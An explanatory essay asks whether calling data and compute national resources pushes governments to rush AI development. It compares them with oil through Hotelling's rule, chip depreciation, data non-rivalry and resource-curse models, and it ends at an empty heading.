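# Does treating data and compute as national resources push states toward rushed AI development?

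## What does it mean to treat data and compute as national resources?

Most governments treat the oil and minerals under their soil as property of the nation, to hold, develop or sell for its benefit. Since the mid-2010s, a growing number have described data in the same terms, and more recently computing power. Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on very large collections of text, images and other records, using specialised chips that run for weeks in data centres. A country without its own data or chips has to get the technology from somebody else. Officials who speak of "strategic resources" or "national assets" mostly want to reduce that dependence or keep more of the income at home. The worry is that this way of thinking also leads them to rush AI development.

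### The vocabulary

Data here means the records that AI systems learn from, such as web pages, bank transactions, hospital files and factory sensor readings. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run those systems. Treating either as a national resource means describing and governing it as an asset that belongs to the nation, which should hold, develop or trade it for its own benefit.

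The other terms come from the economics of oil and mining. A rent is income from an asset above what its owner needs to keep it in use. If a barrel of oil costs $20 to produce, including a normal return for the investors, and sells for $70, the rent is $50. Rent-seeking means trying to capture such income through political favour instead of producing something of value, for instance by lobbying for an exclusive licence. The resource curse is the claim, which economists still dispute, that natural-resource wealth harms a country's growth, institutions or peace. Resource nationalism is a government's effort to gain more control over the resources on its territory, or more income from them, by means ranging from higher royalties to seizure. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, often filled with resource income. Norway's, built from oil revenue, is the best known.

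Data has become worth claiming for states partly because the freely available supply is running out. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have used up most of the data on the open web, according to *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a brief from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. The data that remains scarce is held by firms and institutions, where a government has some say over who gets it.

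### Where the framing comes from

The legal idea of national resources is much older than today's AI. On 14 December 1962 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1803, on permanent sovereignty over natural resources, by 87 votes to 2 with 12 abstentions. The United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources* traces the resolution to two debates, one about how to finance development in poor countries and the other about what the right of peoples to self-determination should include. Chile had proposed in 1952 that this right should include control over natural wealth.

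Under *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1803 (XVII)* (1963), states may set the terms on which anyone explores for or extracts their resources. They may also nationalise them on grounds of public utility, security or the national interest, provided they pay appropriate compensation. They must exercise this right for national development and the well-being of their people, and must honour investment agreements they have freely signed. Nothing in this legal idea requires states to develop their resources quickly. The terms they set may include "restriction or prohibition", so a government exercises its sovereignty as fully by leaving its oil in the ground as by pumping it.

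The comparison of data with oil came from advertising and was about commercial value. *Data as a commodity*, a page by the ICO, the British data protection regulator, traces "data is the new oil" to the title of a speech that the mathematician Clive Humby gave to the Association of National Advertisers in 2006. The idea that data belongs to a people has a separate origin, which is awkward for governments. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) dates one version of it to 1998, when Indigenous nations in Canada asserted, against the federal government, rights of ownership, control, access and possession over their data.

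States began treating compute as a national resource later than data. On 12 December 2025, at a summit in Washington, the United States and six partners (Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) signed the Pax Silica Declaration, a US-led agreement on the supply chains behind AI. Yew and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary for economic affairs, who introduced it by saying that the twentieth century "ran on oil and steel" and the twenty-first "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it". The comparison is Helberg's own, and neither oil nor steel appears in the signed text, which Australia published as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). But the signatories expressed much the same idea by listing "compute and semiconductors" among "strategic stacks", together with energy, minerals refining, transport logistics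 and frontier models.

The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding, as Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information notes in its *MDDI Statement on Singapore's Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), but it has spread quickly. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a Washington technology-policy institute, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Union signed in June, shortly after the Commission adopted its own "Technological Sovereignty Package", according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that in November ten countries, including India and the United States, signed a further statement, the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to treat the protection of critical technology supply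 chains as a shared endeavour.

### Four policies under one phrase

A government that calls data or compute a national resource may mean that the nation owns it, that it should stay on national territory, that the state should pay for more of it, or that the state can use access to it in bargaining with other countries. These policies would affect the pace of AI development in quite different ways, and failing to distinguish them causes a good deal of confusion.

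**Ownership.** India came closest to claiming national ownership of data outright. Its draft e-commerce policy of February 2019 said that "India and its citizens have a sovereign right to their data" and that foreigners had no more claim to it than to an Indian coal mine, as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *India wants exclusive rights to the tonnes of data* (2019). According to BloombergQuint's *Draft E-Commerce Policy Says Data Is 'National Asset', Restricts Foreign Access*, the draft also called a country's data a national asset "that the government holds in trust", while granting individuals ownership of the data they generate. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if a shopper owns her purchase history, it is unclear what the government holds in trust. In *Submission in response to the draft e-commerce policy*, Ranganathan objected to the whole approach because it treated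 data as something to extract for an unspecified kind of development.

China has gone further in practice, though it makes a weaker formal claim to own data. Its five-year plan of March 2016 defined data as a "basic strategic resource", and in April 2020 the leadership made it a fifth factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. That label treats data as an economic input but does not settle who owns it. The Data Twenty Articles, a 2022 policy document, avoids exclusive ownership. As China IPR (2026) explains, it separates the rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to sell products made from it, so several parties can have a claim on one dataset. The state hardly needs to own data to control it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which views China through the lens of rivalry, argues that Beijing opened the data market only once it had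 the laws to oversee it.

Since January 2024, Chinese firms have been able to record data as an asset on their balance sheets. By December 2025, 136 listed companies had done so, for a total of 3.8 billion renminbi. That averages about $4 million per company, which is fairly small for a factor of production. The Commission suspects that some of the companies mainly wanted their finances to look stronger.

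A state that treats data and compute as **territory** requires or pays firms to keep data, or the machines that process it, inside the country. The Indian draft of 2019 would have given online retailers three years to move their data to India. The government has since softened its tone. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter in the finance ministry's annual Economic Survey of January 2026, proposes incentives for storing data locally and calls for the value of domestic data to stay in India, but leaves room for data to cross borders. Keeping data inside a country does not guarantee control over it, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data that they store abroad. Chatham House, the London think tank, cites a Canadian government paper of November 2025 that warned of such foreign legal claims on data held in Canada.

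According to Chatham House, South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025, and the country's lead strategist wants "full-stack" control, with no critical part dependent on a foreign company or government. Over 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only "a handful" have backed one with dedicated investment in sovereign compute, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). A strategy without funding is unlikely to speed up AI development.

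Government policy documents also focus on a narrow part of the AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and uses a count of how often 117 policy documents mention each one. About a third of the mentions are of four elements: public subsidy and state investment, standards bodies, the rules of the place that hosts the data, and domestic or "sovereign" datasets. The documents never mention a third of the elements, many of which are industrial inputs.

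A state that controls a resource others need can gain leverage abroad by offering or withholding it. Under President Biden, the United States planned to cap chip sales to most of the world, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the Pax Silica initiative a reversal of that approach, since its members promise "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology. In June 2026, MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that nearly three dozen countries had signed a further declaration under the initiative, committing themselves to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. An initiative for sharing the technology has thus also become a place where governments agree to regulate it lightly. The signatures alone don't show whether any country promised light regulation in order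 to get chips.

### Strong and weak AI sovereignty

Governments usually call these policies "sovereignty". *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) defines AI sovereignty as domestic control over the data, compute, talent and energy that AI requires. Sovereignty is strong if every input is domestic, and weak if trusted allies supply or control some of them. By that definition, most countries have settled for weak sovereignty. They buy chips from Nvidia, the American designer that also markets "sovereign AI" to governments, or build on Chinese models that anyone can download. Pax Silica is an agreement to organise weak sovereignty among friendly countries.

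Frazier expects such arrangements to be temporary. He argues that as AI matters more to national power, states will come to see any dependence on another country as intolerable and will move towards the strong version. The World Economic Forum, by contrast, says the countries doing best choose layer by layer what to build and what to get from partners. Liu and Turobov's figures make the strong version look out of reach for nearly every country. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland supply nine of the 137 elements, but only one is produced or operated in Switzerland. Vietnam has four on its territory and one linked to a Vietnamese firm. Neither a local headquarters nor a local factory gives the government control.

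A government that wants strong sovereignty is more likely to rush, because it has to build things its allies already have and will measure itself against whoever is ahead. A government that accepts weak sovereignty can buy what it lacks and take its time, though it may also adopt its suppliers' views on regulation.

### What counts as rushed

Development is rushed when a state builds or deploys AI sooner, or with less testing and oversight, than it would choose to without pressure from rivals, revenue needs or interested parties. Speed alone is weak evidence of rushing, since a state might build quickly because the benefits are large and the risks small. Nobody can directly observe what a state would choose without pressure, so in practice one has to look for signs of that pressure, such as a review cut short, an exemption for a favoured firm, or a minister who defends a deadline by pointing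 to another country.

Rushed AI development can take three forms: building data centres and power plants fast, deploying AI in offices, hospitals or armies before the people there can handle it, and releasing models without properly checking for faults or dangerous abilities. A country can easily have one without the others. In June 2026, three Chinese agencies reportedly restricted small data centres and steered new projects into central hubs, after local governments had built without coordination and left capacity underused. That construction rush was wasteful, but it does not show how carefully anyone tested the models.

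India's Economic Survey is an even better illustration, because it accepts the resource framing but mostly advises patience. It rejects chasing frontier-scale models as a poor use of scarce money. It also warns that "rapid, uncalibrated deployment" could displace workers faster than the economy can reabsorb them, and it stresses getting the pace of adoption right. Outlook Business' *Late Entry An Edge, India Can Chase Inclusive, Resource-Efficient AI Path* highlights the Survey's view that a late start is an advantage and that safety cannot wait. Yet according to ThePrint, the Survey also recommends less stringent compliance on data use for small companies, research laboratories and firms that develop Indian or sovereign AI models.

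### The claim, and its main rival

The claim is a causal chain that begins when officials come to see data or compute as a national resource. This leads them to claim, localise, fund or bargain with it, or to do so on a larger scale than they otherwise would. The policy then changes what ministers, companies and foreign governments stand to gain or lose, so they build sooner, deploy sooner or test less. Any of these steps may fail to lead to the next. In most of the 60-odd countries with a strategy but no dedicated compute money, the process may never have got far enough to change incentives.

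Treating data and compute as national resources could change incentives in three ways. First, when a government hands out subsidies, licences or access to public data, firms compete for these privileges, and the winners and their patrons want results before the privileges end. Second, states may race each other. A government that regards compute as a strategic asset will tend to see a rival's stockpile as a threat, and the rival will reason the same way. Export controls may intensify this cycle, which Frazier calls a self-fulfilling prophecy because defensive moves produce the hostile world that each country feared. Third, safety oversight may weaken, because the state also has to regulate the industry and may be reluctant to find fault where it has invested money and prestige.

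Frazier's essay presents most of this chain, but as an argument illustrated with examples. He observes that the French hosts of the February 2025 Paris AI summit gave much of their attention to promoting Mistral, the national AI company, and attracting capital, whereas earlier summits had stressed safety. He also notes that President Macron courted investors with pledges to "simplify" EU regulation. The episode fits the claim well, but it fits equally well with a government that wanted growth and would have courted the same investors without invoking sovereignty.

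The main rival explanation is that states would hurry whatever words they used. Chatham House, reviewing national strategies, finds a range of motives for building AI at home, including security, economic growth, better public services, bargaining power between the United States and China, and the protection of national values. A state can have any of these motives without thinking of data as a kind of oil. Britain's 2025 defence review promises innovation "at a wartime pace" for military reasons. Japan has a shrinking workforce to compensate for. In South Korea, Yew and colleagues report, part of the impetus came from OpenAI's GPT-4, which described the Dokdo islets as disputed between Korea and Japan, contrary to the Korean government's position. If motives like these explain the hurry, officials are using resource language to describe decisions they have already made, perhaps because it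 helps them secure funding, and dropping it would not slow AI development.

The Indian case gives some support to a position in between, that the framing may have little effect on the overall pace but still influence where the money goes, who gets the data and which firms escape the stricter rules. Researchers could test these possibilities by comparing governments that face similar rivals and have similar technology but think differently about ownership, or by following one government before and after it claims a resource. AI policy is too new to offer many such comparisons, but there are decades of them for oil and minerals. Those lessons carry over only if data and compute are enough like oil.

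## How far do data and compute resemble oil?

Oil's most important property for the pace of development is that it lasts when left in the ground. A government that leaves a field untouched for ten years still has the oil and may get a better price for it. Data and compute don't quite share this property, and they differ from each other about as much as either differs from oil.

| | Oil | Data | Compute |
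|---|---|---|---|
| Does use exhaust it? | Yes | No | Hardly: chips wear out slowly |
| Can several parties use it at once? | No | Yes, by copying it | Only by dividing up the capacity |
| Does it keep its value unused? | Yes, and the value may rise | Partly: some records go out of date | No: newer chips undercut it, and unused hours are lost |
| Can it move? | Yes, once extracted, but the field cannot | Yes, almost instantly, unless law or secrecy prevents it | Chips can; a working data centre stays put, though foreigners can use it remotely |
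| Who earns the rent? | Largely producing states and oil companies | Mostly firms that collect and combine it | Mostly chip designers and manufacturers |
| Does the state sell it or buy it? | Producing states sell, the others buy | Usually neither: it grants or restricts access | Most states buy it, or host foreign owners |

### Why oil can wait

In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling worked out how the price of an exhaustible resource should move if its owners can choose when to sell. He found that in a competitive market, the net price (the market price minus the marginal cost of extraction) must rise at the rate of interest (Livernois, 2009, *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*).

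The reasoning is easiest to follow with the barrel that costs $20 to produce and sells for $70, leaving a rent of $50. If the interest rate is 5%, an owner who pumps the barrel now and banks the $50 will have $52.50 in a year. If she expects oil to sell for $75 by then, she does better to leave the barrel where it is, because it will bring in $55. If she expects $71, she should pump now. Other owners make the same calculation, and their decisions move the price. In the example used in the Minneapolis Fed's *The Optimal Extraction of Exhaustible Resources*, oil costs $100 today and owners expect $110 next year. They hold back supply until today's price reaches about $105, at which point selling and waiting pay equally well. With price p, a constant extraction cost c and interest rate r, the rule is

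p(t) − c = (p(0) − c) · e^(rt)

At 5% interest, the $50 margin would grow to about $82 in ten years, and the price of the barrel to about $102. Oil in the ground is thus an asset like any other. According to Gaudet, an economist at the Université de Montréal, it must earn a return just high enough for its owners to hold it instead of investing elsewhere.

Actual prices have followed the rule poorly. Tests mostly found no steady upward trend in the prices of copper, lead, iron, zinc and petroleum, probably because new technology kept lowering costs and nobody knew how large the reserves were. But the comparison with AI depends only on the weaker claim that an owner of oil can wait at little cost beyond the interest. She loses this option if she needs the money at once or fears that somebody will take the oil field from her first.

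### Why an idle chip loses money

Suppose a government buys a $1 billion cluster of AI chips with a five-year life and no scrap value, then leaves it switched off for a year. If its value falls evenly, the cluster loses $200 million. At a 5% interest rate, the government also pays or forgoes $50 million in interest. The total is $250 million, or roughly $685,000 a day. A government that left $1 billion worth of oil underground for the same year would bear only the $50 million in interest, which a rise in the oil price might offset.

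Switching the cluster off would save very little. According to *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. In that proportion, the cluster's owner would save about $24 million a year. Oil owners can avoid a good part of their costs by waiting, because they don't pay them until extraction, but owners of compute pay nearly all of theirs before the first calculation.

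Chips age, and the computing time they provide cannot be stored as oil can. *Datacenter Delusions*, a 2025 essay by the policy analyst Anton Leicht, points out that a country can build a strategic petroleum reserve or fill its gas stores for the winter, but cannot stockpile the output of AI models. Even if a chip never aged, its owner would lose a day's income for every day it sat idle.

Leaving chips idle until rents rise does not pay in the way that leaving oil in the ground can, because using chips now does not stop their owner from charging more for them later. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, rented for more than $8 an hour that summer, according to Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, an industry newsletter. By October 2025 a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour, but by March 2026 the rate had recovered to $2.35. An owner would have gained by not signing a long contract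 in October, but if she had switched her chips off until March, she would have lost five months of rent.

### How long chips last

The five-year chip life in the example is a reasonable middle figure, though estimates depend on what "last" means. Chips hold up well physically. Zeoli reports that Google's cloud service retired its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that the operators of one research cluster had to replace fewer than 1% of its A100 and H100 chips a year.

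Company accounts assume shorter lives for servers. The largest cloud companies once spread the cost of servers over three or four years and now use five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened the life of most of its own to five and a half. Amazon also took charges of about $920 million for equipment it decided to retire early. The investor Michael Burry accuses these companies of understating depreciation by some $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper doesn't find their estimates unreasonable, since firms with different replacement plans can properly assume different lives, and a firm that assumes too long a life has to take the loss later.

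Resale prices show a steeper loss of value. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected second-hand prices for two older Nvidia chips. The V100, launched in 2018 at $10,000, sold for about $60 by March 2026, a fall of 99.4%. The A100, launched in 2020 at $12,000, had fallen by 84.2%. Yet the old chips still worked. The researchers ran a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s for a year and used it to serve a large language model, though with much higher electricity use. As Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, a chip can be economically obsolete while it is still running.

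This disagreement does not change the direction of the idle-cluster result. The idle year would cost $125 million plus interest if the chips last eight years, and $333 million if they last three. Assuming that chips lose value evenly probably understates the cost of missing the first year, because chips earn most when they are new. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought for $40,000 in 2023 will earn about $101,000 after running costs over six years, nearly a third of it in the first year. However, 2023 prices were exceptional, and buyers should not count on them.

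Delay costs less if it comes before the chips arrive. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre and found that starting a year late would cost about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. That is still more than doubling its electricity price would cost. A government that hosts or owns data centres therefore has a financial reason to speed up permits and grid connections.

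A state that wants to keep its chips in use has less reason to skimp on testing, because the chips can run university research or safety tests on an unreleased model. The pressure to release comes more from the models, which can quickly lose sales to newer ones. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) followed sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between AI models by changing one line of text. A typical frontier model lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival firms took about four fifths of what it lost.

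On these figures, a six-month safety review would be expensive for a state that has paid for a national model and wants to sell it. But the figures may overstate the loss, because OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch and the market grew so fast that the typical surviving model earned only about 8% less after a year, even though its share collapsed. Losses also depended on what the model was used for. A frontier model's share halved in nine weeks in programming but did not decline in translation. A model that a government commissions for its own language and public services may lose less from a delay than one meant to compete for programmers, though nobody seems to have measured this. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that the know-how a developer carries from one model to the next loses only about 40 to 50% of its value a year, so a state that wants something durable would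 do better to invest in its engineers than in any particular model.

### Why it can pay to buy late

Before a state buys compute, it has an incentive to wait, because the price of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study published in September for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

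Suppose a tax authority wants ten million old case files summarised to a fixed standard, which would cost $13 million today. If it waits a year and the trend holds, it will pay about $1 million. It should start now only if having the summaries a year earlier is worth $12 million. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a slower decline, five- to tenfold a year, but even at fivefold the authority would save more than $10 million by waiting.

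Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given level of performance falls fastest just after that level first becomes available, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is less than fivefold a year. Buyers therefore gain more from waiting if they want the newest abilities than if they are content with older ones.

A government that buys chips also gains less from waiting than one that buys AI services. Much of the saving from waiting comes from better models and software, which can often run on chips the government already has. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen six times as fast as the cost of computing power. Chip prices can also rise for a while, as H100 rental prices did. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

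Waiting does not help a government that wants to match the leading country, because the leader will have moved on by next year. The resource framing could do some harm by encouraging governments to compare themselves in this way. A ministry that thinks of AI as a service can decide how good it has to be and buy when the price is right, whereas one that thinks of compute as a national stock will tend to compare its holdings with those of other countries, which always gives it a reason to buy now. If it then reserves the chips for some future need, as it would oil, it will have bought them too early and will use them too late.

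### Data is not used up, but exclusive access is

Once a refinery takes a barrel of oil, nobody else can have it, but a hospital can let competing companies train models on the same X-rays and still have them. Economists call goods that can be shared this way non-rival. Jones and Tonetti (2020) built a model of the economy around this property in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*.

Many users can use the same data at once, so sharing it multiplies the benefit. If ten hospitals each hold 100,000 X-rays, pooling them lets each hospital train a model on a million instead of 100,000, without taking any new ones. Pooling ten tanks of oil brings no such gain, because the total amount of oil stays the same. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms may nevertheless hoard their data because they fear that a competitor who gets hold of it will drive them out of business. Society then loses uses of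 the data that would have cost almost nothing. Jones and Tonetti find that giving the property rights to consumers comes close to the best outcome, since consumers weigh their privacy against the income from selling to many firms. Their *Consumers should own their data* uses Tesla as an example. If Tesla drivers could sell their driving data to several carmakers, they would pay more for the car, but safer cars would arrive sooner.

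A state that reserves data for its own companies is acting like a firm that hoards data. It may have good reasons, such as protecting privacy or security, or helping local firms get started. But while restricting oil exports leaves a country with more oil to use at home, restricting data exports doesn't leave it with more data. It preserves the country's exclusive access, which can be sold only once. After a foreign company has copied the national health records, the country still has them but has lost most of its bargaining power over them.

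*Is data nonrivalrous*, a reply from the CGO, an American research centre, objects that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. The objection has some force, because data behaves more like a rival good when its value depends on only one party knowing it. Two banks can both use the same record of a customer's debts, but a trader who knows something about tomorrow's prices loses the benefit once everyone knows it.

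Data is non-rival, which removes one reason to hurry. Two countries that share an oilfield may race to pump it because each barrel that one extracts is gone for the other, but using a dataset does not deplete it. A government that takes two years to write privacy rules for its health records may lose a head start, and some of the records will become outdated, but it will still have them. It should worry more about releasing them hastily, since it cannot recall the copies.

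### Most countries buy compute

Oil-producing governments earn rents because they own something scarce that others want to buy. In AI, the scarcest input is advanced chips. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) describes how Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train leading models, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of them. Most of the rent goes to companies like these, their shareholders, and the governments that can tax them.

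Most governments that speak of compute as a national resource have to pay to import it. In 2025 the United States hosted around three quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute, China 14%, and the European Union less than 5%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Bank of America research that computing equipment makes up about 80% of the investment in a current data centre. If a country without a chip industry builds a $1 billion data centre, roughly $800 million therefore goes abroad, and the country has to spend that again when the chips need replacing, every three to six years.

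Hosting a data centre brings in construction work, some jobs and tax revenue, and a government can regulate machines on its own soil more easily than machines elsewhere. But AI companies come to sell a resource to the host state, as Yew and colleagues note, whereas foreign oil companies came to buy one from it.

A few countries may become significant exporters of compute. Leicht estimated in 2025 that the United Arab Emirates could control 5 to 10% of the world's compute if everything went to plan. In the 2010s, about 5% of oil production made a country a major oil power. He estimated that the European Union's planned "gigafactories" and France's larger projects would together account for perhaps 2% of compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a single-digit share could give a country or bloc influence comparable to that of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, if it could credibly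 threaten to take the capacity offline.

Carrying out the threat would hurt the exporter. An oil exporter that cuts production keeps the oil and may sell it later at a higher price. A compute exporter that cuts off its customers can never sell the unused computing time, and its chips age in the meantime. It also risks losing access to the next generation of chips from its own suppliers. But its customers have no reserves of compute, so the cut would affect them immediately.

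### Which lessons from oil should carry over

Rent-seeking should carry over best from oil, since a licence to use public health data or a share of a subsidised cluster can be as worth lobbying for as a drilling concession. Firms will probably lobby hardest where governments hand out scarce access on unclear criteria. Oil's lessons should also apply almost unchanged to the minerals that go into chips, because these are natural resources too. Van de Graaf reports that China refines 80 to 90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths, and warns that developing countries may gain little from AI if they only supply raw materials.

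Data and compute should mostly lack the effects that oil has on a country through easy revenue. A government that imports its chips has to tax or borrow to pay for them, so it cannot use compute to replace tax revenue. The exceptions would be countries that earn large rents from chips or AI services, such as Taiwan and the United States, and perhaps the Gulf states if their data centres become profitable. Taiwan and the United States both had large, diverse economies before the AI boom, so they are unlikely to end up like a state that has little besides oil.

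Companies may have the advantage in bargaining over new data centres, as governments with good fields do over oil. An oil company has to go where the oil is, so the government can take its time and demand better terms, but a company building a data centre can go to another country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. In their ranking of ten countries by expected returns, a one-year delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth. Governments that want to host compute are therefore under pressure to approve it quickly, and the pressure will probably be greatest on those with little else to offer.

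Public ownership may also affect oil and compute in opposite ways. A state oil company that pumps slowly can claim to be saving the nation's wealth for later generations, and under Hotelling's rule it may be right. The manager of a state-owned cluster can't claim this, because unused computing time can't be saved. Governments that treat their chips like oilfields will leave some public clusters half idle, but those that understand this difference should run their chips at least as hard as private owners do.

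## Does resource wealth weaken governments?

Oil gives governments easy money, which few can expect from data or compute. Since the 1970s, political scientists and economists have argued over whether such money makes governments less accountable and less competent. The question matters for AI because governments decide how much testing a model needs and whether a company has broken the rules. A government weakened by easy money would probably do this badly, and would find it harder to resist anyone who wanted to develop AI quickly.

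### States that live on rents

The oldest explanation is about taxes. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, described a "rentier state" as one that receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. According to *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013), Beblawi later added that the money must go directly to the state and that only a few people work to generate it, while everyone else helps to distribute or spend it.

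When a government receives money from oil sales abroad, it can cut taxes while spending more on services and public jobs. Citizens who pay little tax have less reason to ask where the money goes, and the government can afford to buy off people who might otherwise organise against it. Smith and Waldner (2021) sum this up as "no representation without taxation" in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, a sceptical history of this research.

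The link between taxes and scrutiny has some experimental support. In a later review with the same title, Ross (2015) describes a field experiment by Paler with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. Villagers monitored their officials more after a treatment built around taxation, but not after one built around a windfall. Comparisons between countries also support the theory, but Ross calls the correlations "somewhat fragile". This may be because the data are poor, as governments often conceal what they earn from oil.

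*Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, a working paper on a new revenue dataset, stresses that the theory depends on where a government's revenue comes from. A country can have a lot of oil without being a rentier state if its government also taxes a large working population.

### When grabbing pays better than producing

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), offer a different explanation, that resources draw talented people away from useful work. Suppose a country has 100 entrepreneurs. Each can be a "producer", who runs a business, or a "grabber", who spends all her time trying to get the oil money through connections, bribes or lawsuits. Producers can get some of the oil money too. The model represents the country's institutions by a number, λ, which is a producer's share of that money divided by a grabber's. If λ is 0, the grabbers take everything,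 and if it is 1, everybody gets the same and there is no point in grabbing.

Say that each business makes a profit of $1 million when all 100 entrepreneurs are producing, and that the oil rents come to $50 million. Each producer then has $1.5 million, including $500,000 in rent. An entrepreneur who closes her business to become a grabber will get 1/λ times a producer's rent. If λ is one half, that is $1 million, so she stays in business. If λ is one quarter, it is $2 million, so she switches and others follow. For everyone to keep producing, λ must be at least

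λ* = R / (R + N · π)

where R is the total rent, N the number of entrepreneurs and π the profit each makes when all of them produce. In the example the threshold is one third. With rents of $25 million it would be one fifth, so a country with more oil needs better institutions to keep its entrepreneurs at work.

More oil can even make the country poorer. In the model, businesses create demand for one another's products, so each entrepreneur who leaves production lowers the profits of those who stay. Suppose λ is 0 and a business earns $500,000 plus $5,000 for every business in operation. With rents of $37.5 million, half of the entrepreneurs produce, half grab, and each earns $750,000. If rents rise to $42 million, ten producers switch to grabbing and each entrepreneur's income drops to $700,000. In total, the entrepreneurs gain $4.5 million in rents but lose $9.5 million in profits.

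Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on 87 countries, using growth between 1965 and 1990, exports of primary products as a share of national income, and an index of institutional quality from 0 to 1. The index averages ratings of the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risk that the government will seize property or break contracts. In a country scoring 0.5, an export share ten percentage points higher was associated with annual growth about 0.7 percentage points slower. The effect vanished at a score of 0.93, which 15 of the countries reached, including Norway, Canada, Australia and the United States. For minerals alone, their estimates imply that it vanishes at about 0.6.

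However, the export share is an awkward measure because bad government can raise it. Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2005) note in *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse* that as the Congo's economy collapsed under Mobutu, little was left besides mining and subsistence farming. The country's heavy dependence on resources was partly a result of how badly it was governed.

The model also treats institutions as fixed. In *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?*, a companion paper, Mehlum and colleagues warn of a "double resource curse" if resource wealth damages institutions that were already bad. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens 2013) explains that such institutions may not recover because leaders who faced few limits on their power before the money arrived have little incentive to accept any afterwards.

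An AI company faces a similar choice if it can either improve its product or lobby for public chips. Since the threshold depends on the size of the rents relative to ordinary profits, a modest subsidy programme in a thriving industry should do little harm. Under this model, a large AI budget is more concerning in a country with few companies that could make money without it.

### Buying the next election

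Robinson and colleagues look instead at a politician who controls the oil and decides how much to pump before an election and how much to leave for later. She can keep the income or use it to hire supporters into public jobs, which improves her chance of winning. If that chance is 60%, a dollar of oil income after the election is worth only 60 cents to her, because she can't spend it if she loses. So she pumps more before the election than would be best for the country.

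How a rise in the oil price affects the politician's pumping depends on whether the rise lasts. If she expects the price to stay high, holding office becomes more valuable, so she hires more supporters, grows more confident of winning and leaves more oil for later. The country then makes better use of its oil but wastes labour, since the people she hires would have produced more in private firms. If the high price is temporary, she hires fewer people and pumps even more than the higher price would justify. Whether a lasting boom leaves the country poorer depends on how easily she can win votes by handing out jobs. In a later note, *Political foundations of the resource curse*, Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2013) admitted an error in how the original paper described the politician's interests, but got the same results from a simpler model.

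A minister who has funded a national AI model is in a similar position. She gets the credit if it launches before the election, but her successor may be the one who benefits from six more months of testing. The temporary boom is the better comparison, because a model held back soon loses customers to newer ones. But ministers also like to open bridges and hospitals before elections, so this pressure doesn't depend on anyone thinking of AI as a resource.

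The two models suggest different remedies. A country where grabbing is the problem needs better courts and safer property rights for businesses, while one where patronage is the problem needs limits on how politicians hire and spend. *The resource curse: Which institutions matter?*, a study published by the Norwegian institute CMI, compared the two explanations using data from many countries. Its main result favoured the grabbing explanation, which concerns the institutions that govern the private sector.

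### A weak effect on growth

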